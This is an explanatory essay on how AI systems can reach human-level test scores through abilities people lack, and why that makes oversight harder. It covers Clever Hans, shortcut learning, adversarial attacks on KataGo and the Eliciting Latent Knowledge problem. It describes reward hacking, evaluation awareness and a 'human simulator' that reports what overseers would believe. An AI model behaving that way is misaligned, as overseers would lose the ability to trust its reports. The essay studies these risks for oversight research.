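# Superhuman component abilities inside human-level AI performance, and what they mean for oversight

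## How a human-level score can contain superhuman abilities

An AI model can match people's scores on a test while using abilities people lack, such as recalling huge amounts of text or detecting patterns too faint for a person to notice. Anyone who interprets that score as they would a person's may misjudge what the model knows, how it will do on other tasks and what else it could do. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing animals more than a century ago.

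### Clever Hans and the rats

In 1904 a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a forefoot. Hans also seemed to read, spell and know the calendar. That September thirteen men examined him, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They split up the job of watching von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and all thirteen signed a statement that they had found nothing that could have served as a signal.

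In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he and Stumpf looked for the signal Hans was using. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers. He also answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 6% when large blinders blocked his view.

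Hans was watching the questioner's head. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed, their heads jerked upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated from later laboratory recordings that von Osten's head jerked by at most a fifth of a millimetre. The questioners were unaware of these movements. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

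*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by the subtly different colours of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s and, unlike Pfungst's work, has no published data behind it, so it is little more than an illustration.

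A component ability, or subskill, is one of the separate skills that together produce performance on a task. Hans's were sharp sight for small movements and the ability to stop his hoof in about a third of a second. A cue, such as the head jerk or the smell of paint, is any feature of the input or setting that helps predict the right answer, whether or not the test's designers intended it to. Substitution means reaching a result with a different mix of component abilities from the one people use, as Hans did by watching instead of adding.

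### Language models, benchmarks and overseers

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Its basic training task is called next-token prediction. The training procedure feeds the model a stretch of existing writing, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. To write, the model picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Many models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

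Next-token prediction rewards accurate probabilities, however the model computes them. A model can favour "56" after "7 × 8 =" because it multiplies, or because that line appeared thousands of times in its training text. Training on human writing also doesn't limit a model to human ability. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on people's observations of the sky that could conceivably find cycles the observers missed.

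Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks, such as medical licensing exams, are human-calibrated tests, meaning that their difficulty, scoring or interpretation is based on how people do the task. Passing a licensing exam is decent evidence of a medical graduate's wider ability, because people who can answer its questions can usually do a good deal that it doesn't test. The same may or may not be true of a model.

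An overseer is a person or AI system that judges a model's outputs or behaviour, for training or for safety, such as a person paid to rate a model's answers or a second model that checks the first one's actions for sabotage. Overseers can give cues without meaning to, as von Osten did. A model may be able to tell from the wording or the setting that it is being evaluated, which researchers call test recognition or evaluation awareness. When an overseer's scores feed back into training, the model may also learn to earn a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

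### Which rules survive which tests

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a system might learn by the tests those rules pass. In their example, a small neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical connections) had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The usual test in machine learning draws new pictures from the same source, so they have the same patterns, and at least three rules pass: going by shape, going by position, or counting the white pixels. The network did very well on this test, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, because it had learned to go by position.

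The table sets out the scheme with two separate changes to the test, one to position and one to size.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall each training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
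| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test but fails when someone changes or removes an unintended cue. Position and pixel count are both shortcuts here. Shape is the intended solution, although Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as intended depends on who is judging. As the last two columns show, a changed test exposes only the rule whose cue it changes. The pixel counter still passes a test with new positions, for example, so the tester has to guess which cue matters.

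People guess badly about how a machine does a task because they start from how they would do it themselves. Geirhos and colleagues call this the same-strategy assumption, the inference that a system that performs like a person must be solving the task as a person does. For example, people naturally suppose that a network that recognises objects uses their shapes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result, a version of a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set for animal research in 1903.

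Some shortcuts require no superhuman ability. Geirhos and colleagues describe a language model, BERT, that did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in a test of reasoning, just by checking for words such as "not". A person could do the same, and anyone who suspected the shortcut could find it by counting words. They also report image classifiers that rely on fine-grained patterns almost invisible to the human eye. A tester who cannot see a pattern has no particular reason to vary it. A shortcut that depends on a superhuman ability therefore leaves the overseer worse off than either a shortcut or a superhuman ability would alone.

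"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, better than experts or better than everyone. Hans saw movements that thirteen attentive observers missed, yet Pfungst later learned to do the same. He stood beside 25 people who were silently thinking of numbers, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he saw the jerk, which all but two of them made. People who watched him work with the horse without knowing what to look for never saw the movements, however closely they looked. For oversight, an AI's abilities should therefore be compared with what the people checking it can detect, given the time and expectations they have.

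Claims of superhuman skill also depend on how fair the comparison was. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023; NLU is natural language understanding) found so many faults in the data and measures behind such claims that it rejected them for the language systems of the time. It added that the same faults ruled out claiming that people were still better. The verdict on those systems is dated, but it is still true that a bad comparison can't support either claim.

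### One score, many mixtures

Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who cheats and does well without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves.

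A worked example shows how wide the gap can get. Take a test of 100 questions. A person reasons correctly on 80 of them and remembers none, so the person scores 80. A model reasons correctly on only half of the questions, but it has also memorised the answers to 60% of them, because the test was in its training text. Researchers call that contamination. Suppose the two abilities are independent, so that the model is no more likely to remember a question it can solve than one it cannot. It then goes wrong only where both fail:

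1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8

The model also scores 80, but 30 of its correct answers came from memory alone. If both then take a test of 100 new questions of equal difficulty, the person still gets about 80 and the model gets about 50. Chance typically moves scores on a test of this length by four or five points, so anyone who checks is likely to notice a 30-point gap.

The first score alone can't reveal the mixture, because different mixtures produce the same result. A model that reasons correctly on 20% of the questions and remembers 75% also gets 80, as does one that cannot reason at all and remembers 80%. The fresh questions measure reasoning separately, because the model can't have memorized them. The calculation also assumes that reasoning and memory are independent. Without that assumption, the same two abilities could produce any score from 60 to 100, depending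 on how much they overlap. The model would score 60 if it remembered every question it could already solve plus ten more, and 100 if its memory covered everything its reasoning missed.

One response is to measure component abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), splits human intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57 in total, with 9 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new long-term memories. The paper also describes "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. Its main example is placing an entire codebase in the text a model can consult at one time, because the model can't learn the code and retain it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that this substitution creates a brittle illusion of generality.

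*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar profile of ten faculties, which places each system on the distribution of scores from a sample of adults. It recommends keeping the tasks private so that no model can have memorised them. Profiles like these would reveal the weak reasoning of the system in the worked example, but they are less suited to revealing its unusual memory. Both lists come from research on people, and both scales stop at or near the top of the human range, so a model that recalls somewhat more than a person and one that recalls a million times more can get the same mark. Burnell and colleagues also expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack, and a list of human faculties has no obvious place to record them.

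Substitution is not always a weakness. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) distinguishes compensation from contortion by what happens when a support is weakened or removed. Looking facts up in a database counts as compensation if the model still works tolerably when the database is noisy or partly switched off, and as contortion if the model's performance collapses. This test is useful but harsh, since many competent bookkeepers would do badly without a calculator. It seems more sensible to ask whether the support will be available when the model is in use. Memorised answers, for example, will be available only for old questions.

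### Two opposite errors

Someone who sees only the score of 80 is likely to credit the model with a competence it lacks. They will expect the model to score 80 on next year's questions, but it will score 50. Von Osten made the same mistake about Hans, and he had a theory of teaching that supported it.

The opposite error is to assume that a model can't do a task because it lacks the skill a person would need. Suppose an overseer believes that a dangerous task requires enough reasoning ability to score at least 70 on a test. The model scores 50 on new questions, so the overseer concludes that it can't do the task. But if the steps have been published and the model can recall them, that score doesn't show whether it can do the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both errors and borrows the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for missing a capacity because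 it doesn't appear in a recognisably human form. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds both errors in popular discussion, where some people infer from fluent text that a model thinks as humans do, and others treat next-token prediction as proof that it understands nothing.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers guard against overcrediting models far more carefully than against underrating them. They argue in part that a model can have an ability even if it uses a different method from people. For example, a model that learns a procedure for addition that works on any numbers can add, however strange the procedure is. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would be using a shortcut. On this view Morgan's rule is sound as far as it goes, but showing that a model works differently from people doesn't show that it is using a shortcut. Only the evidence from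 changed tests supports that claim.

The rest of their argument concerns failures that have little to do with the ability being tested. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

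Even when a model fails a changed version of a test, the reason can be unclear. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter analogies, puzzles that show how one string of letters changes and ask for the same change to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards that reply. The lower score fits both explanations, and telling them apart requires a test that keeps the shuffled alphabet but removes the need to count.

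## Theory: why models acquire abilities people lack

### Predicting text and writing it

Language models learn mainly by predicting what people have written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that this training does not limit a model to the writers' level of ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 first and has to factor it to give 89 a high probability. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage this for large primes.

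More ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists did not know beforehand. Writers spend hours on paragraphs that the model has to predict token by token. People also make mistakes, and training rewards the model for predicting which ones. On this view, a system only as able as a person would predict text badly, and people are worse than language models at guessing the next token.

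Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, agreed that perfect prediction is far harder than being a person. But he doubted that we can infer much from this about actual models, which are nowhere near perfect. He compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. To win every time, you would have to break the code. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, and the difficulty of perfect play would be a poor reason to call that program brilliant.

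Christiano also pointed out that the training objective doesn't determine how a model thinks at a given level of ability. Suppose a model has to predict how a news story will turn out. It could predict the outcome directly, using patterns learned from millions of stories. Or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and follow those steps to the outcome. Researchers can ask for both predictions and compare their accuracy. If the second is more accurate, much of the model's useful thinking comes from imitating human reasoning. Christiano thought each route was better in some ways, with direct prediction benefiting from tacit knowledge of news stories that models have and people lack.

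Limited computing power also affects which abilities a model acquires. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and training favours the uses of it that most improve accuracy. Predicting someone's random slip of the pen would take enormous computation and barely improve accuracy. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may be to reproduce the person's faulty reasoning, which would make the model more like a human. Critics who made this argument accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion that human ability is not an upper limit for a predictor, but they rejected his further suggestion that a harder task makes inhuman thinking likely. Their objection seems right, because we can infer little about how a network thinks from the difficulty of its task until we know what is easy for it to learn.

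### Five ways an imitator can win

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay by the economist Tom Cunningham, describes five mechanisms that could produce the extra ability.

The first is noise. If nine people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent and of similar size, the average of the nine is typically off by only a third as much as one person's estimate. A model that has learned the whole spread of human answers can give the middle one. (A model that picks an answer at random from the spread, as language models often do when they write, throws this advantage away.)

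The second mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. The mechanism fails on subjects where the people who write the most are the least reliable, so the model will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

Interpolation, the third, combines things that no one person knows. Cunningham's example is easier to follow with numbers filled in. Suppose the reading on a dial is made up of three unknown quantities, and three switches determine whether each one is added or subtracted. Anna has seen the dial show 8 with everything added and 4 with the second quantity subtracted, so she knows that the second quantity is 2. Ben has seen 8 with everything added and 6 with the third subtracted, so he knows that the third is 1. Neither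 can say what happens when both are subtracted. A model trained on both their notebooks can:

8 − (2 × 2) − (2 × 1) = 2

Anyone who had read both notebooks could do the same sum, so the model's advantage here is that it has read more. Cunningham suggests that translating between two languages could be a real case if no living person knows both, though he knew of no confirmed example when he wrote.

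The fourth mechanism is better priors, meaning better assumptions about what sort of pattern to expect. As early as the 1950s, simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a handful of cues. If a language model picked up a cycle in the sky that astronomers had missed, whether it used the cycle could depend on how a question was worded. Given "Where will Venus be on 16 June?", the model would predict an astronomer's answer, which would come from the astronomers' theory. Given "On 16 June Venus was observed to be", it would predict the observation, and might use the cycle. An overseer who asked only the first question would conclude that the model could predict Venus's position no better than the astronomers.

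The fifth reason is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive paragraph or an attractive picture without being able to produce one. A model that learns to predict their judgements can search through possible paragraphs for the one they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that this is less impressive than it looks because the human writers may not have been trying to please those raters.

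His mathematical model also shows the limits of imitation. If one person writes down everything they have seen, and an AI model trained on that writing generalises exactly as they do, it ends up with the same beliefs and errors. If the person writes down only part of what they have seen, the AI model does worse than they do. If people write confidently about things they don't know, the AI model blends their errors with other people's knowledge.

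Cunningham then defines four grades of superhuman performance. In the formulas, a is the correct answer to a question, c is the model's answer, hᵢ is the answer of person i out of m people, and E is the average over all questions. The model meets a grade if its average squared error, E[(a − c)²], is no larger than that grade's threshold. The essay's formulas contain two mistakes. The first two formulas divide by n instead of m, and the last takes the smallest value of a − hᵢ before squaring, which selects the person who gave the highest answer instead of the person who came closest. The corrected thresholds are as follows.

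| Standard | The model has to match | Threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the typical person | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 13 |
| Medium | the average of everyone's answers | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 6.5 |
| Strong | the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 8 |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 0 |

In the example, two people answer two questions. One person gets the first question exactly right and is 6 too high on the second. The other is 4 too low on the first and exactly right on the second. A model with an average squared error of 7 beats the best single person (8) but loses to the average of their answers (6.5). In other cases, such as when one person is always right, the best person is harder to beat than the average, so medium and strong have no fixed order.

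Cunningham thinks that averaging and specialisation can easily reach the first three standards, and that the last, super-strong standard requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. But averaging can sometimes meet the last standard too. If one person's estimates are always 4 too high and another's are always 4 too low, a model that averages them is right every time and beats both people on every question. In a large crowd, somebody will hit the right number by luck, and the super-strong standard compares the model with that lucky guess. The distinction is still useful for oversight. If a model beats every single person only by being a specialist in everything, an overseer could in principle find the right specialist to check each answer, but no such specialist exists if the model beats the best person on each question.

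### Why training favours easy cues

Which rule a network actually learns depends on how training adjusts it. Take a network that chooses between two answers, and let the margin m be how strongly it favours the correct one, so that m is negative when it is wrong. Training commonly uses the logistic loss, a penalty equal to log(1 + e^−m). The strength with which each example pulls on the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, is in proportion to

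1 / (1 + e^m)

An example pulls with a strength of 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0), 0.018 when it is confidently right (m = 4), and 0.982 when it is confidently wrong (m = −4).

Suppose a cue gives the right answer on all 100 training pictures. At the start of training, the pictures' combined pull on the network is 50. Once the network has learned to use the cue and reached a margin of 4, the combined pull is 1.8. Less than 4% of the original pull is then left for learning the intended rule, even if that rule is just as accurate.

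*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this. The gradient is the full set of adjustments computed from the examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that, in a simplified network, making one feature stronger can weaken the trained network's response to another. It gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get all the positions right by learning chess or by following the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn anything more, even though the page contains everything it would need to learn chess.

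An experiment in the same paper used handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, whereas a network that saw the digits in grey got 73.0%. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could not do better than 75%, and colour predicted the label better than shape did during training.

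In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can rely on a simple feature and ignore a complicated one that predicts the answer at least as well. They joined pictures of digits to photographs of vehicles, with every zero above a car and every one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures made no difference to the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits destroyed their accuracy. The networks ignored the vehicles entirely, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had nothing else to go on. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and several complicated ones were always right, but the networks still used the simple one and got about 95%. All of the data was artificial, built so that simplicity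 could be defined exactly as the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes.

A cue that sometimes fails leaves more pressure to learn something else. Suppose the cue is wrong for 5 of the 100 pictures. The network stops increasing its reliance on the cue at a margin of about 2.9, where the 95 pictures that fit the cue pull toward it with a strength of 0.05 each and the other five pull away from it with a strength of 0.95 each. The intended rule is right about every picture, so all these pulls favour it, with a combined strength of 9.5. Whether that is enough for the network to learn the rule depends on the network and on how rare the exceptions are.

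In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network that was meant to learn a rule, whether two features agreed, but could also use a third feature as a cue. They proved that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. When exceptions, where the cue gives the wrong answer, are extremely rare, the cue then suppresses the rule, so accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions. In their simulations with more exceptions, the network learned the rule later in training, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the cue.

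A strong cue can even help a network learn the true rule, if the cue has exceptions. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. None of 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule when the cue was right half the time, and so useless, but 23 of 30 did when it was right 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang think that once a network had mastered the cue, the ordinary examples stopped affecting its training much and the exceptions dominated, with roughly 9 to 17 times the influence. Their measurements of this influence fit the explanation but do not prove it, since nobody changed the influence directly. One-layer networks showed the opposite pattern. A third of the simplest ones learned the rule when the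 cue was right half the time, and none did when it was right 90% of the time.

A network can also deal with the exceptions by memorising them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. One feature was always right. A second was right 90% of the time but ten times larger in scale, and the rest were random noise. The model got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of new ones when the second feature was reversed. It had used that feature for the 90% and identified the remaining examples by their noise. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the training method favouring large margins, and show that a loss favouring equal margins would lead the same model to the right feature. People given those 1,000 examples could not have memorised the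 noise, and would have had to look for a better rule.

Starvation is probably not the whole explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that training methods that don't use gradients also find simple solutions. One proposed reason is that far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so any search is more likely to find a simple one.

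None of this yet explains why a model would pick up a cue too faint or too complicated for people. Part of the answer is that "easy" means easy for the network. Nothing in the loss refers to human eyesight or memory, and a fine pattern of pixels may be easier for an image network to use than an outline. The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data. With N training examples, the length in bits is

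cost of describing the rule + N × bits wasted per example

where the wasted bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible. Take some invented figures. A crude cue costs 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 per example, the intended rule costs 1,100 and wastes 0.1, and a very complicated cue costs 11,100 and wastes nothing. The crude cue gives the shortest description up to 2,500 examples. From there to 100,000 the intended rule is best, and beyond that the complicated cue wins. More data thus cures one sort of shortcut and eventually brings in another.

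Marty and colleagues tested this on digits that carried three clues: the shape, a colour, and a pattern of dots down one edge drawn from a bank of random patterns. A network could use the dots only by memorising the bank. The networks moved from one clue to another broadly as the theory predicted. If large language models behave the same way, the huge quantity of text they train on is a reason to expect them to use complicated cues as well as crude ones. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model may predict a token from a memorised phrase, a sentence template, the style or the topic. Its loss falls as soon as one of these works, whether or not it has learned the reasoning behind the passage.

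### Substitution in chess and Go

In game-playing programs, one very strong ability can make up for a weak one. Ben Millwood, writing about why "human-level" is a poor threshold for AI risk, suggests that when computers first beat the best chess players, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions. The computers won because they searched so many more sequences of moves. He concludes that a machine may not need every skill that people need for a task. He also raises the speculative question of whether a machine that lacks good judgement about which research to pursue might make up for it by trying every promising direction at once.

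Go provides better evidence, because researchers searched for the missing skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so imitating people does not explain its strengths or its gaps. The researchers trained a second program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This second program could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but not the network's weights.

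The researchers first trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked that trick and trained again. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo failed to predict. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Letting KataGo examine 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional, lowered the attacker's win rate only to 72%.

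Amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though it beat KataGo, a program that beats champions. Wang and colleagues also report that human experts can learn the ring attack and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Millwood remembers the weakness as one that intermediate players could exploit, which goes somewhat further than the paper. KataGo became strong enough to beat the world's best players without reliably noticing when a big group was about to be captured, a skill that anyone asked beforehand would surely have called necessary. Ordinary games hardly ever exposed the gap.

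KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result and found that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo. After the developer added positions from that version too, the researchers trained another with a bigger and longer ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. People find all these positions easy to handle. The extra training made the attacks less successful, and larger-scale training might do better, but KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without acquiring the general skill.

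### Answers the overseer cannot check

The Go attack worked because somebody could see who had won. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, deals with cases where the overseer can't see the result. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the locks and other machinery, and it predicts what the cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it shows the diamond still there at the end.

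Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI may have had to work out that the thief would come and what the picture would look like. The AI then has the information that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video don't. The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", rewarding correct answers in cases where people are sure of the answer.

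The AI can do well at this in at least two ways. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the report as describing a "direct translator", which gives the answer that the model's own internal information supports, and a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person would reach from the limited evidence they can see. Whenever the person is right, both give the same answer and get the same reward. The answers differ when the thief has covered the camera, but people cannot label such cases and therefore leave them out of the training.

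Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because training then favours the simulator over the translator. Suppose the overseers label 1,000 cases and are fooled in ten of them. A perfect translator answers those ten correctly, is marked wrong and scores 990, while a perfect simulator repeats the overseers' mistakes and scores 1,000.

The problem arises only if the AI can find out something that the overseers cannot, such as a faint cue in the sensor readings or a fact it recalls from a document none of them has read. If the AI had the same evidence as the overseers and no better abilities, the two ways of answering would almost always give the same answer. A human-level score on a test does not rule out such an advantage.

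Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that would work even under unfavourable conditions, and they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. They did not claim that training would produce a simulator. Someone who wants to know what to expect from a typical model can reasonably find their standard too strict.

The translator may be simpler than the simulator, because it only has to read off what the AI has already worked out, whereas the simulator must also work out what a person would think. If so, training that prefers simple rules should prefer the translator. But nobody can say in general which of the two is simpler. The AI may represent the vault in terms that don't correspond neatly to "diamond" or "stolen", which makes translation hard. A language model has also had a lot of practice at predicting what people would conclude, because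 much of its training text contains such conclusions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising complicated or slow reporting, and for each penalty they could describe a case in which the simulator was penalised less.

Others hope to get the information out without relying on the model's answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track whether a statement is true. These findings support the report's premise that models hold information they don't always express, but they do less to solve the problem of extracting it. A pattern that tracks the truth looks just like one that tracks what people believe on every statement where people are correct, so researchers have the same difficulty separating the two that arose in training.

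With more time or better instruments, overseers would notice the covered camera, and there would be fewer cases where the translator and the simulator give different answers. Some would remain as long as the AI could detect something the overseers could not. The objections do not refute the narrower claim that reward alone cannot distinguish a translator from a simulator on cases where both give the same answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often overseers are misled.

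### How common and how connected

We can't tell from theory how many such abilities a real model has. Cunningham's mechanisms depend on who wrote the training text and what they left out, which nobody has measured for the whole internet. The proofs about cues apply to networks with one or two layers and a single cue that the researchers planted. A large language model has an unknown number of cues, and they may interfere with one another. KataGo shows that a superhuman player can have a basic gap, but finding that gap took a purpose-built attacker, and we can't infer from it how many others there are.

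Theory also leaves open how closely a superhuman ability is tied to a model's other skills. Suppose a model writes code for graphics chips that runs faster than any engineer's. At one extreme, the skill works like a separate tool attached to a weaker system. The model can use it but learns nothing from it, and an engineer could split it off into a small program with little loss. At the other extreme, the skill comes from general skills and strategies that the model can also apply to, say, chemistry or deception after a little practice. Researchers who think about AI risk disagree about where present models fall between the two and whether they are moving towards the second.

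If the skill is separate, an overseer can learn most of what there is to know by testing it on its own, and a poor score in chemistry means the model lacks ability there. If the skill is connected, the same score may only mean that the model hasn't yet had the practice. An overseer could find out which is true by giving the model a small amount of training in the second field and seeing whether it improves faster than a similar model that never acquired the first skill.

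## Comparisons of people and models on single abilities

The most direct way to find a superhuman component ability is to give people and a model the same narrow task and compare their scores. It is hard to make this comparison fair, because a task format that suits a model often doesn't suit a person.

### Guessing the next token

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so this is the obvious ability to compare. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on it with an online game in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. A player saw the start of a web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the following token. Sixty people, either connected with the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses for $30 an hour. They got 29% right on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020,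 got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player.

At the time, people wrote far more coherently than a model of that size, but writing requires finding only one sensible continuation, not estimating how likely each one is, as prediction does.

The token format put the players at a disadvantage. The website accepted only tokens, but the players hadn't studied how the models' vocabulary splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the format, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

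Players also had little practice. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Five hours is very little compared with a model's training, so this shows only that people don't improve quickly. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the models' lead, because GPT-Neo-1.3B, a larger model in the same family, scored about the same on text from its training collection (54.5%) as on text held back from it (54.7%).

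Accuracy counts only a predictor's first choice, but language models are trained to give a good probability to every possible token. Perplexity measures how well they do that. If a predictor gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, and its perplexity is 2 to the power of its average loss. For example, if it gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and another 1/32, its losses are 1 and 5 bits, the average is 3, and its perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

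Nobody can state a probability for each of the 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues asked for ratios instead. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought one of the wrong ones twice as likely as the right one and the other half as likely. The ratios are 1, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5, so the player gave the right token a probability of 1/3.5, or about 29%.

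Asking for 50,000 ratios would be no easier, but a few likely tokens make up most of the sum. The researchers therefore had GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, propose the alternatives, and then corrected for how often it proposed each one. If it proposed one token ten times as often as another, each answer about the first counted a tenth as much. In this second game, players saw a passage and two tokens, the real one and GPT-2's, and chose one of 11 confidence levels between 1% and 99%. Players would have had an unfair clue if they could recognise GPT-2's proposals, so the researchers designed the scoring to make giving honest ratios the best strategy.

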